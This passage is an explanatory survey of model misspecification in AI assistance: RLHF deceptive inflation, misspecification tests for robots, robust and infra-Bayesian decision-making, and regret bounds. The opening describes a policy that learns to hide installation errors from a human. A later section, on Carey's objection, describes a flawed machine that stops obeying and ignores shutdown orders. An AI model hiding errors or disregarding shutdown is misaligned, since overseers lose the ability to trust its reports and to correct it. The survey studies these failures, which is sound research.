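With unlimited feedback, the machine learns to hide errors, and more feedback only increases its confidence that hiding them is right. It would learn to install normally if the person believed that more than five in six empty logs meant a hidden failure.

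Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes the person overrate what happened. Too much suspicion can cause the reverse problem, which they call overjustification. If a person usually assumes that a silent log means no work was done, the machine learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. They prove a result for cases where what the person can see is a fixed function of what happened. If this kind of training then leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal and rules out one that is, the learned policy has at least one of these two faults.

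Modelling what the person sees and believes sometimes fixes this. In four small simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that knew the person's beliefs found it in three. But even a learner with a perfect model of the person and unlimited data may be unable to work out what she wants from her feedback. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her feedback depends only on an average of how much she values the two kinds of success. A learner could conclude that she greatly values successes with suppressed messages and dislikes the others, without contradicting any of her feedback. This problem is non-identifiability rather than misspecification. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some of the conclusions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than the standard method does.

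Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback does identify what she wants, and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be very large if her feedback barely distinguishes between some of the possibilities. To use this robustness result, a designer needs to know that the feedback is sufficient and roughly what people believe when they see an empty log.

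### When the human's picture of the world is wrong

So far the human has had limited information but no false beliefs about how the world works. In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) studied what they call the helper-AI problem, in which a human and a machine want the same thing but disagree about the transition probabilities, and the machine is right. The machine commits to a policy, and the human then does what seems best to her.

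Suppose a human and an AI share control of a car, and the human overestimates the danger of driving fast. She can take over at any time, but doing so carries a penalty of 0.5.

| Lane | True value | Value she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 6 |
| Middle | 7 | 5.7 |
| Fast | 10 | 2 |

Driving alone, she would choose the slow lane and earn 5. A machine that assumes she shares its model picks the fast lane. She takes over and moves to the slow lane, which leaves them with 4.5, so she would have been better off without the machine. A machine that knows what she believes picks the middle lane. She would prefer the slow lane, but not by enough to take over, so they earn 7.

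Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the machine never does worse when it knows the human's model than when it assumes the human's model matches its own. They also prove that assuming a match loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policies the two could follow together, where e is now the L1 difference between the two models. This bound is four times the one in the simulation lemma. With γ at 0.95, as in their experiments, the bound exceeds the largest possible value once e is above 0.026.

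The experiments simulated a highway like the one above, and a grid where the pair had to collect food and maintain a shelter. In both, a machine that knew the human's errors did considerably better than one that assumed she made none, and better than the human's own plan. When the penalty for taking over was small, the machine that assumed no errors did worse than the human would have done alone. An earlier version, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), reports that the machine could help even when the human's model was far from correct, and that its beliefs about that model didn't need to be accurate.

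This result is encouraging for a benefit theorem because it shows that a machine can help people whose beliefs are badly wrong. But it assumes that the machine has the correct model of the world and the same reward function as the person. A machine with a wrong model would use the same method to steer a person away from a better choice.

In the highway example, her ability to take over limits the damage. If her beliefs are right and the machine's are wrong, she accepts a lane only if leaving it would gain her at most 0.5. She therefore loses at most 0.5 compared with driving alone, whatever the machine believes. This protection requires her to see which lane she is in, and it weakens if the machine can make taking over worse for her.

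## Whether a machine can notice that its model is wrong

A person who can take over limits the harm done by a machine with a wrong model, but only if she notices that something is wrong. It would help if the machine could notice too, but it can't tell from its posterior, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses in the model class only with one another.

### Testing a whole class of models

A specification test compares the hypotheses with the data. If a hypothesis is correct, the data should have certain properties. If the data fail this test for every hypothesis in the class, the whole class is probably wrong.

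The learner in the earlier example considers only a 0.2 coin and a 0.7 coin, but the coin it watches is fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it favours the 0.7 coin by about 800,000 to 1. But a 0.7 coin would produce 50 heads or fewer in only about one in 45,000 runs of 100 tosses, and a 0.2 coin would almost never produce 50 or more. A learner that checked this would reject both hypotheses, even though it had assigned nearly all its posterior probability to one of them.

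The econometrician Halbert White published a more general test in 1982, the information matrix test. It compares the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations with the log-likelihood's average curvature. Both are ways to calculate how much information the data contain about a parameter, and if the model is correct, they differ only by chance. For the earlier model, which assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2, the variance of the slope is 4 and the curvature is 1, so with enough data the test rejects the model. The test is unreliable with little data, and a rejection doesn't show whether the error matters for any decision.

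### Disobedience as a warning sign

Milli and colleagues designed a test for robots that take orders. It relies on a property of the maximum-likelihood robot, which acts on the feature weights that make the observed orders most probable.

Suppose such a robot has received only one order. If some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one, scaling those weights up brings the probability of the order as close to 1 as we like. The robot's estimate will therefore favour the ordered action, and the robot will obey. (The proof caps the size of the weights at a large number, since otherwise there would be no most probable set.) The robot disobeys a first order only if no weights make the action best. With the right features this should be rare, so frequent disobedience suggests that features are missing.

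The test has three steps:

- For the first B rounds, the robot obeys every order.
- For each of these orders, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had ever received.
- If the share it would have obeyed is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, the robot obeys all later orders too. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of the weights.

With B = 10, one failure lowers the share to 90%, so if ε is below 0.1, that failure makes the robot permanently obedient. The initial period of obedience is an example of what Milli and colleagues call policy mixing, in which the robot sometimes obeys blindly, but less and less often. They show that if the robot's model is right, policy mixing doesn't reduce the advantage the robot eventually reaches.

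In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that used the first ten orders for the test earned more than a robot without the test when features were missing, and did as well when none were. They don't report how often the test gave false alarms. A wrong assumption about how careful the human is can't cause a false alarm, because it only rescales the estimated weights and leaves the robot's choices unchanged. That guarantee doesn't extend to a robot that averages over its posterior. Such a robot may also disobey a sensible first order because of its prior, so they could not identify a simple property to test for.

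The test detects large gaps in the robot's list of features but is poor at detecting small ones. The simulations had ten actions with random features. If the robot sees only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so an order for any of the other eight fails the test. If it sees nine of the ten features, every action is best under some weights, so no order can fail. Missing one feature does little harm when all ten matter equally, since the robot still achieves about 95% of the best action's value, but it could do great harm if the missing feature mattered most.

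### When every explanation makes a person look irrational

If a person cares about something the robot's model leaves out, her choices will look bad under that model. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used how bad a push looks to decide how much a robot should learn from it. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's model includes the distance to the table but not to people. Her push also happens to move the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup lower.

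The robot can avoid this mistake by checking whether an easier push would have had the same effect on the features it knows. It estimates her apparent rationality as

β = k / [2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is her actual push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Suppose she pushes in a plane, so k is 2, and only the downward part of the push affects the distance to the table. If she pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 0.5 sideways, β is 4, and she probably did want the cup lower. If she pushes with 3 downwards and 4 sideways, β is about 0.06, and she probably wanted something else.

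Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded how they pushed the robot. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017). They used these data to estimate how likely a push with a given β is to concern a feature in the model. The lower this probability, the less the robot updates from the push, and at zero it doesn't update at all.

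They then tested the method with another 12 participants on four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot's model lacked the feature that the participant had to correct. In these tasks, the method led to significantly lower regret than learning from every push (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find the robot any better at understanding or completing the task. This is expected, since the method prevents false lessons but doesn't teach the robot the missing feature.

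These results are good evidence that the method works for the kinds of error its designers had in mind. But the designers calibrated it on pushes that concerned the same features as the test, including the cup's height and angle. A designer who doesn't know which feature is missing can't collect calibration data for it.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations. The robot considers 19 sets of weights, each combined with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It can raise an alarm if the most probable β is low for every set of weights. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

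| What people were teaching | Did the robot know the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, with the person in a different position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered; from others, low confidence in every objective |
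| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration; the right objective from all 12 together |

In the third case, some routes that avoided the person's body also kept well clear of the laptop. The robot could explain these routes well with a feature it knew, so nothing indicated that its model was wrong. In the fourth, the robot's formula for closeness rewarded dropping the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so they looked irrational even though the robot had the right feature.

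Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model. A low β might mean that the person cares about something else, has a false belief, or is clumsy. A specification test rejects a combination of assumptions but doesn't identify which of them is false.

### Asking about what is missing

A person can often clear up this ambiguity if the robot asks her. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that people taught badly. When someone pays attention to a feature, such as how upright a cup is, its value barely changes between her demonstrations, while the values of features she ignores vary widely. But wide variation is equally consistent with her not caring about a feature and with her being too busy with the others to control it.

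The robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not attend to that feature. It then names the features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to what they show about the named features.

In a study with 12 participants, Merker and colleagues compared this method with asking for new demonstrations without guidance, and with first showing participants what the robot had learned so far. On a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst available routes, the reward rose by 0.021 with the explanation, fell by 0.018 without guidance, and fell by 0.016 when participants first saw what the robot had learned. Most of the gain came from the weighting. Without it, the reward fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When the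 researchers applied the same weighting to all three groups, the differences were not significant. The explanation is still useful because it provides a reason to assume that people attended to the named feature.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot ask a person to choose between two routes instead of giving another demonstration. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and picks the pairs of routes from which it expects to learn the most. In simulations, this improved the reward by 13% on average after five questions, compared with a standard method for choosing questions. In a study with another 12 people, discarding the misleading information about neglected features and telling people which feature to watch each significantly improved the reward after ten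 questions. Telling people which feature to watch also reduced their perceived workload.

Telling people to watch one feature becomes harmful if it goes on too long. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Wrongly diagnosing a well-taught feature as neglected also does harm, because the robot discards what it learned correctly and has to learn it again.

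Neither user study tested whether the robot could diagnose which feature people had neglected, because the researchers gave it the answer. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, which a language model can shorten by removing those it classifies as irrelevant. The robot can therefore ask about a poorly taught feature only if the designers listed it and the language model didn't wrongly remove it.

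### Errors that cause no alarm

Some errors show only in situations the machine hasn't met. If a model is wrong in one situation out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 situations reveals the error, and it takes about 3,000 situations to reduce this chance to 5%. Some errors can't appear in the training data at all. For example, if an obstacle is always in the same place during training, nobody can show a robot how to treat it elsewhere.

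The usual reply is to collect more varied data. Bobu and colleagues argue that a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all the data when the data are more varied. Their results support this. The demonstrations revealed the missing feature when the person was in one position, but some did not when the person was in another. The reply is reasonable when designers know what to vary, but weaker for a machine whose actions will create situations nobody has seen, because harm may be the first sign that its model is wrong.

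A wrong model may also fit every possible observation. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no test based only on behaviour can reject false preferences paired with a suitable bias. More varied observations don't help. A designer can add assumptions that rule out the false explanation, but the test can't check those assumptions.

Large model classes have a milder form of this problem, since some hypothesis will fit almost any single push or demonstration. The machine then needs many observations that no single hypothesis can explain together before it can detect an error. Milli and colleagues advise giving a robot too many features rather than too few. Extra features make the model more likely to include what matters, but they also weaken tests such as the one based on first orders.

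A third problem is that the machine uses its own model to run the test. Carey makes this objection to policy mixing with a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It records both as the same action, and when it chooses that action it always performs the bad one. In each round of the initial period, the person orders the good action and the machine predicts the order correctly, as far as its records show. Its model therefore appears perfect, and it passes the test. It then stops simply following orders and performs the bad action in every round. If the good action is worth 1 and the bad one −1, the person loses 2 per round for as long as the machine runs. If the good action is to shut down, the machine permanently ignores instructions to do so.

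Checks that don't depend on the machine's categories can catch this error. A person who compared what she ordered with what the machine did would notice the difference immediately. But the machine itself would still not have detected the error, and she would need a way to stop the machine, which is a good argument for Carey's separate shutdown module.

### What to do after an alarm

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person could stop and ask what she meant, and that a robot carrying out a task on its own could ignore the input it can't explain and continue. They also propose, as future work, that the robot switch to a larger model class, which would need more data and computation.

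Ignoring the input is reasonable only if the robot's existing plan is acceptable. The faulty machine in Carey's game also treated an order it couldn't explain as a random slip, and then took the action worth −50. When none of the robot's hypotheses explains an input, the robot has reason to doubt its plan as well as the input. Stopping to ask is therefore better if stopping is safe and the person can answer.

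Milli and colleagues' robot instead obeys every order after an alarm. This works in their simulations because the human knows what she wants and usually orders a good action. But an alarm could also mean that the orders are bad. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not obey a child who accidentally switches it to manual control.

Suppose that, compared with stopping, obeying gains 2 if a missing feature caused the alarm and loses 10 if an erratic person did. Obeying is then better only if the probability of a missing feature is above 10/12, or about 83%. The test doesn't supply this probability, so the designer needs a second model of people to decide what the machine should do when the first one fails. A designer who has the machine switch off must also assume that stopping is harmless, which may be true for a robot arm but not for a car on a motorway.

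An imperfect test can still be worth having. Suppose a machine's model is right for 80% of people, whom it benefits by 2 each, and wrong for the other 20%, whom it harms by 10 each. Without a test, the average effect is −0.4. Suppose a test detects three quarters of the wrong models and gives a false alarm for 10% of the right ones. If the machine's response to an alarm leaves people neither better nor worse off than they would be without the machine, the average effect becomes +0.94. If the response leaves them 5 worse off, the average is −0.21. Even in the better case, 5% of people lose 10 each without an alarm, so the benefit holds only on average. To prove even that, the designer would have to know how often the test misses a wrong model, including models that are wrong in ways nobody has thought of.

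## Guarantees that hold for a whole set of models

A machine that can't reliably detect errors in its model could instead choose actions that work tolerably well under many models. A benefit theorem already covers every model in its class, but each model usually has to specify the probability of everything that could happen. If a model can be a partial description, the theorem can cover every world that fits the description, including worlds too complicated for the machine to represent.

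### Credal sets and worst cases

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that every mixture of two members is also a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A single distribution has to give blue one definite probability, but a credal set can include every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and blue a probability from 0 to 2/3.

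The usual way to choose with a credal set C is to maximise the worst expected value, a rule called maximin:

choose the action a with the largest value of min over P in C of E_P[reward of a]

In the worst case, a prize of 1 is worth 1/3 for drawing red, 0 for drawing blue, 2/3 for drawing any colour except red, and 1/3 for drawing any colour except blue. Maximin therefore prefers red to blue and "not red" to "not blue". Many people in experiments make the same choices, although no single probability for blue makes both choices best.

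Credal sets weaken the realizability assumption, as the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose a learner watches an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the learner to compute. Any single distribution the learner can work with assigns probabilities to the odd bits, and these may be badly wrong. But the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0 contains the true distribution whatever the odd bits are. The learner can therefore predict the even bits confidently without assuming anything about the odd ones.

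### When the worst case favours asking

In the hotel example, Rob can book an expensive room for Alice, ask her first, or do nothing. With a uniform prior from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 − 41e if Alice's answer is wrong with probability e. If Rob knows only that e is between 0 and 10%, asking is worth 36.4 in the worst case, so a maximin Rob books without asking.

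Now suppose Rob is also unsure about the prior, and the whole range of values may lie up to 45 lower. The lowest range runs from −55 to 45, which makes booking worth −5 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, the good bookings contribute 0.45 × 22.5 = 10.125. If she always approved the bad ones by mistake, they would contribute 0.55 × (−27.5) = −15.125. With e at 10%, asking is worth 0.9 × 10.125 − 0.1 × 15.125 = 7.6.

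| What Rob is unsure about | Worst case if he books | Worst case if he asks | Worst case if he does nothing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's error rate | 40 | 36.4 | 0 | Books |
| Her error rate and the range of values | −5 | 7.6 | 0 | Asks |

Rob's choice depends on how much lower the range could lie. He books if the largest possible shift is at most 15, and asks if it is between 15 and 65. Beyond 65, even asking has a negative worst case, so he does nothing.

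Suppose Rob instead allows every distribution over values from −55 to 90, including one in which the booking is certain to be worth −55. With a 10% error rate, asking is worth −5.5 in the worst case, so Rob does nothing. He would still do nothing if the possible loss and the error rate were much smaller, as long as neither was zero. Robustness can therefore make a machine act without asking, ask, or become useless, depending on what its designers put in the set.

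Maximin does provide a benefit theorem. Doing nothing is worth 0 under every model, so the best worst case is at least 0. Alice is therefore no worse off on average with Rob than without him under any model in the set. In the second row of the table, she gains at least 7.6. But if her error rate is really 50%, which the set excludes, and the range is the lowest one, asking leaves her 2.5 worse off on average.

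### Robust planning and penalties for distance

Engineers and economists used worst-case planning long before anyone applied it to AI alignment. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for robust Markov decision processes. In these, every state and action has a set of possible transition probabilities, and the planner assumes the worst member at each step:

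V(s) = max over a of min over P in the set for (s, a) of [reward + γ · average of V over next states under P]

Suppose the earlier device, which earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, has somewhere between a 0 and 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. A robust planner values it at 50.3, instead of the 100 it is worth if it never breaks down, and so prefers a device that reliably earns 0.6 per step, worth 60. This choice gains about 10 if the first device's chance of breaking down is 1% per step and loses 40 if it is 0.

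Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that most research on learning in robust decision processes also assumes that the set of transition probabilities is a ball around some central model and that the learner's training data come from that model. These assumptions suit a robot that trains in a good simulator and then works in a building slightly different from the simulated one. But they require a good simulator and a learner whose model class contains it.

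A ball has a sharp edge, so a model just inside it counts fully and a model just outside it not at all. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced the edge with a penalty. The agent has a reference model q and considers every other distribution p, but a distribution counts for less the further it is from q:

value = min over p of {E_p[reward] + λ · KL(p ‖ q)} = −λ · ln E_q[exp(−reward/λ)]

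A small λ means that the agent greatly fears misspecification. For example, suppose a bet wins 3 if a coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. Under q, the coin is fair and the bet is worth 1. With λ = 10, the minimum occurs when the probability of heads is about 40%, where the bet is worth 0.6 and the penalty adds 0.2, for a total of 0.8. With λ = 1, the total is about −0.33, so the agent declines the bet.

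Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues extended this in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) to a set Q of models that the agent has reasons to take seriously, such as rival scientific theories. The penalty now depends on the distance from p to the nearest model in Q, so the distributions outside Q form what they call a "protective belt" around it.

The rule follows from axioms about an agent with two rankings of its options. One ranking contains only the comparisons that the agent can justify, so it may be incomplete. The other determines what the agent chooses, so it must be complete. The consistency axiom requires the agent's choices to follow every justified comparison. The caution axiom requires the agent to take a sure outcome unless it can justify preferring the uncertain option. Further axioms give the models in Q their special status. One requires the agent to be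 indifferent between two options that have the same outcome with probability 1 under every model in Q.

Plain maximin over Q is the special case in which λ is infinite. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that it is the only rule of this kind that is "misspecification neutral", meaning that if one option is at least as good as another under every model in Q, the agent always ranks it at least as high. Maximin therefore protects an agent that doesn't know which model in its set is right, but gives no extra protection if all of them are wrong.

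The penalty gives people some protection of this second kind, but not against harms that every model in Q rules out. Suppose Q contains only the off-switch prior from 5 to 95. If the human is rational, acting at once and deferring have the same outcome for every value in that range, so the indifference axiom requires the machine to treat them as equal.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A machine that will interact with people for a long time should also learn which partial description is right. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, combines credal sets with ordinary Bayesian learning. Each hypothesis is a credal set, and the agent has a prior over the hypotheses. It values a policy by

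Σ over hypotheses of (prior probability) × (worst expected value within that hypothesis)

The agent is therefore pessimistic within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses, which stops one terrible hypothesis from dominating every decision. If the agent gave 1% probability to a catastrophe that no action can prevent, taking the worst case over all hypotheses would make all its options look equally bad. In the weighted sum, the catastrophe lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so the agent's choice depends only on the hypotheses that make up the other 99%.

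Partial descriptions are especially useful when the environment contains something that can predict the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask. The agent can decline to bet or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answers have no influence on the truth, considers the bet favourable. But Omega knows how Bob would answer each question and, if he would get at least one wrong, asks one of those. Bob would get at least one wrong three quarters of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent that allows for any method Omega might use to choose the question declines to bet, because every way of betting loses money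 on average in the worst case.

Bob could also escape by adding a hypothesis about a hostile predictor, if he thought of it. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to add one, because its existing hypothesis doesn't specify Omega's method.

### Learning without refusing information

A maximin agent can prefer not to receive free information. Neth's example of such a machine depends on dilation, in which a precise probability becomes a wide range whatever the agent learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that dilation partly undermines Good's theorem on the value of free evidence, but also cites work by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele suggesting that some of the theorem survives.

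Kosoy explained on the AXRP podcast that the usual update, which conditions every distribution in the set separately, makes the agent abandon its best plan. A good maximin plan often hedges between several possible futures. Once the agent knows which future it is in, it ignores the others and no longer has a reason to hedge. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by also recording, for each distribution, how probable the observed future was and how much reward the plan would have received in the futures that didn't happen.

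In Neth's example, an agent can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads or losing 1 on tails. Before deciding, it learns whether "the coin landed heads" has the same truth value as an unrelated claim, whose probability x could be anything. Betting regardless of what it learns has an expected value of 1 for every x, so that is the best plan. But if the agent learns that the truth values are the same, its probability of heads becomes x, and under the usual update it declines the bet.

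Under the infra-Bayesian update, the agent also counts what its plan would have earned if the answer had been "different":

| Choice after hearing "same" | Value from this branch | Value from the other branch | Total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2x − 0.5 | 1.5 − 2x | 1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 1.5 − 2x | 1.5 − 2x | −0.5 |

The agent bets, as it planned to, and has no reason to avoid the information. Evaluating complete plans also helps with sequences of bets. Suppose one bet wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and a second does the reverse. An agent that knows nothing about the coin declines both if it judges each bet separately, but accepts both if it evaluates complete plans, because together they earn 5 however the coin lands.

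The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on events it knows did not happen. In a case that Kosoy defends, Omega flips a fair coin. On heads it asks for $100. On tails it pays $1 million, but only to an agent that would have paid on heads. The infra-Bayesian agent pays after seeing heads, because the policy of paying was worth almost $500,000 on average before the flip. Someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities matter will regard this as a waste of $100. More generally, philosophers haven't settled how credal sets should respond to evidence. The article *ambiguity coherence and performance* (2025) examines a recent alternative called Alpha Cut, which avoids some of the main criticisms of the usual update, and finds that Alpha Cut has its own problems.

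### What the regret bound promises

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned these ideas into a learning problem with a provable guarantee, and Appel and Kosoy generalised it. In each of T rounds, the machine takes an action, receives an observation, and calculates a reward between 0 and 1 from the action and the observation. A model M gives a credal set of distributions over observations for each action. M is true if, in every round and after any history, the actual distribution lies in the set for the action taken. An adversary who knows everything the machine has done can therefore choose any distribution in that set.

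The regret against a true model M is

T × (the highest reward per round that any action guarantees under M) − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment consistent with M. The benchmark is thus the maximin value of a true model, which may be well below what the best action would actually have earned.

Suppose a true model in the class is "A earns at least 0.6 on average, and B could earn anything". The learner's average reward will then approach 0.6 or more. If B in fact always earns 0.9, the learner can meet this guarantee without finding that out. But if the class also contains the model "B earns at least 0.9", that model is true as well, and the benchmark rises to 0.9. Appel and Kosoy emphasise that a learner with low regret against every true model does about as well as the highest average reward that any of those models guarantees. This is the main reply to the charge of excessive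 pessimism.

They choose this benchmark because a stronger one can be unattainable. In some robust decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The weaker benchmark is also why they can allow nature to react to the machine. Such reactions break the guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues for online assistance games.

Their general theorem bounds the regret by

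2T · D + A + 2Tδ

D measures how much reward the machine must give up while it still can't tell the models apart. A bounds how much it overestimates the reward, and δ is the probability that the bounds on its estimation errors fail.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor that makes money if the model is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the model's credal set. Another bettor makes money if the forecasts are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning, so neither kind of error can persist. With 1,000 models and a δ of 1%, the total squared error against any true model is at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

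For two families of problems, regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. One is the robust linear bandit, in which linear equations connect each hypothesis with the outcomes it allows. The other is the robust decision process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT). The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3). The new bound can still take many episodes to become useful. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret per episode falls to 0.1 after about 50 million episodes. The benchmark is at most 1 per episode.

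The theorem can serve as a benefit theorem if the class contains a modest true model, such as "if the machine stays idle, the person earns at least 0.5 per round". Her average reward is then guaranteed to approach at least 0.5, even if every other part of every model leaves her behaviour unspecified. One application Appel and Kosoy intend is a household robot that describes objects with ordinary probabilities and people with sets. Describing people this way assumes much less about them than any behavioural model in the usual assistance game.

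But the machine must be able to calculate the reward from what it observes. The guarantee therefore covers unknown environments and unpredictable people, but not unknown preferences. The modest model must also remain true whatever the machine has done. If an early experiment can permanently ruin the person, staying idle afterwards no longer earns her 0.5, so the model was false from the start and the theorem doesn't protect her.

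### The first infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind, for simple problems with no changing state. They stored each credal set as a list of its corner points, since the worst case is always at a corner and updating creates no new corners. When the set contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

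In Aryal and colleagues' first test of robustness, one slot-machine arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step. The robust agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4 and falls at most 0.3 per step short of the better arm. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better could fall 0.5 short. This comparison favours the robust agent, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same ranges would also choose the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The robust agent also never switches, even if the first arm has done better for thousands of steps. This is sensible if an opponent might lower the first arm's probability once the agent switches, but wasteful otherwise.

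A second experiment does contain a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The robust agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which but doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents do assign one, and Aryal and colleagues tested them with accurate and very inaccurate priors. The greedy Bayesian agent chooses the arm with the higher expected value, while the Thompson sampling agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior.

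| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
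| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The robust agent did as well in dangerous worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. In safe worlds its regret was high, at 39.6. Each choice of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so the robust agent typically chose it 99 times. Since it avoided the better arm, it never collected evidence that the arm was safe.

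These results are better evidence about bad priors than about misspecification. The Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the truth was in their model class. They learned it too late because almost nothing except a catastrophe reveals that an arm is trapped. The prior also had to be very wrong to cause trouble. The regrets in the table imply that a catastrophe has a probability of about 1% per pull, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm has the higher reward will therefore avoid that arm whenever it gives a risky world a probability above 4%, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 is 0.3. A designer who can't say whether the probability of a risky world is 1% or 50% has a good reason to use the robust agent, but one who is confident that it is at least 5% gains little from it.

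Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested planning, not learning. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' regret grows in proportion to time T, rather than √T as in the theory, and that larger problems remain open.

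### What robust learning costs to compute

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case in which a machine can achieve √T regret in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In this case, the machine's actions x are points in one ball and the outcomes y are points in another. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that x and the average outcome must satisfy, and an adversary controls everything else.

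The algorithm works by optimism. The machine estimates which average outcomes are possible for each action. It chooses the action whose worst case looks best, with a penalty that lets it consider outcomes outside the estimate. It repeats that action until the observed average is clearly outside the estimate, then enlarges the estimate and chooses again, which happens only about log T times. The machine may never learn the whole truth, because the adversary may never use some of its freedom, but this does no harm because the outcomes it fails to learn about never occur.

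Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved their original regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants, this lowers the bound on average regret per round from 0.01 to 0.001.

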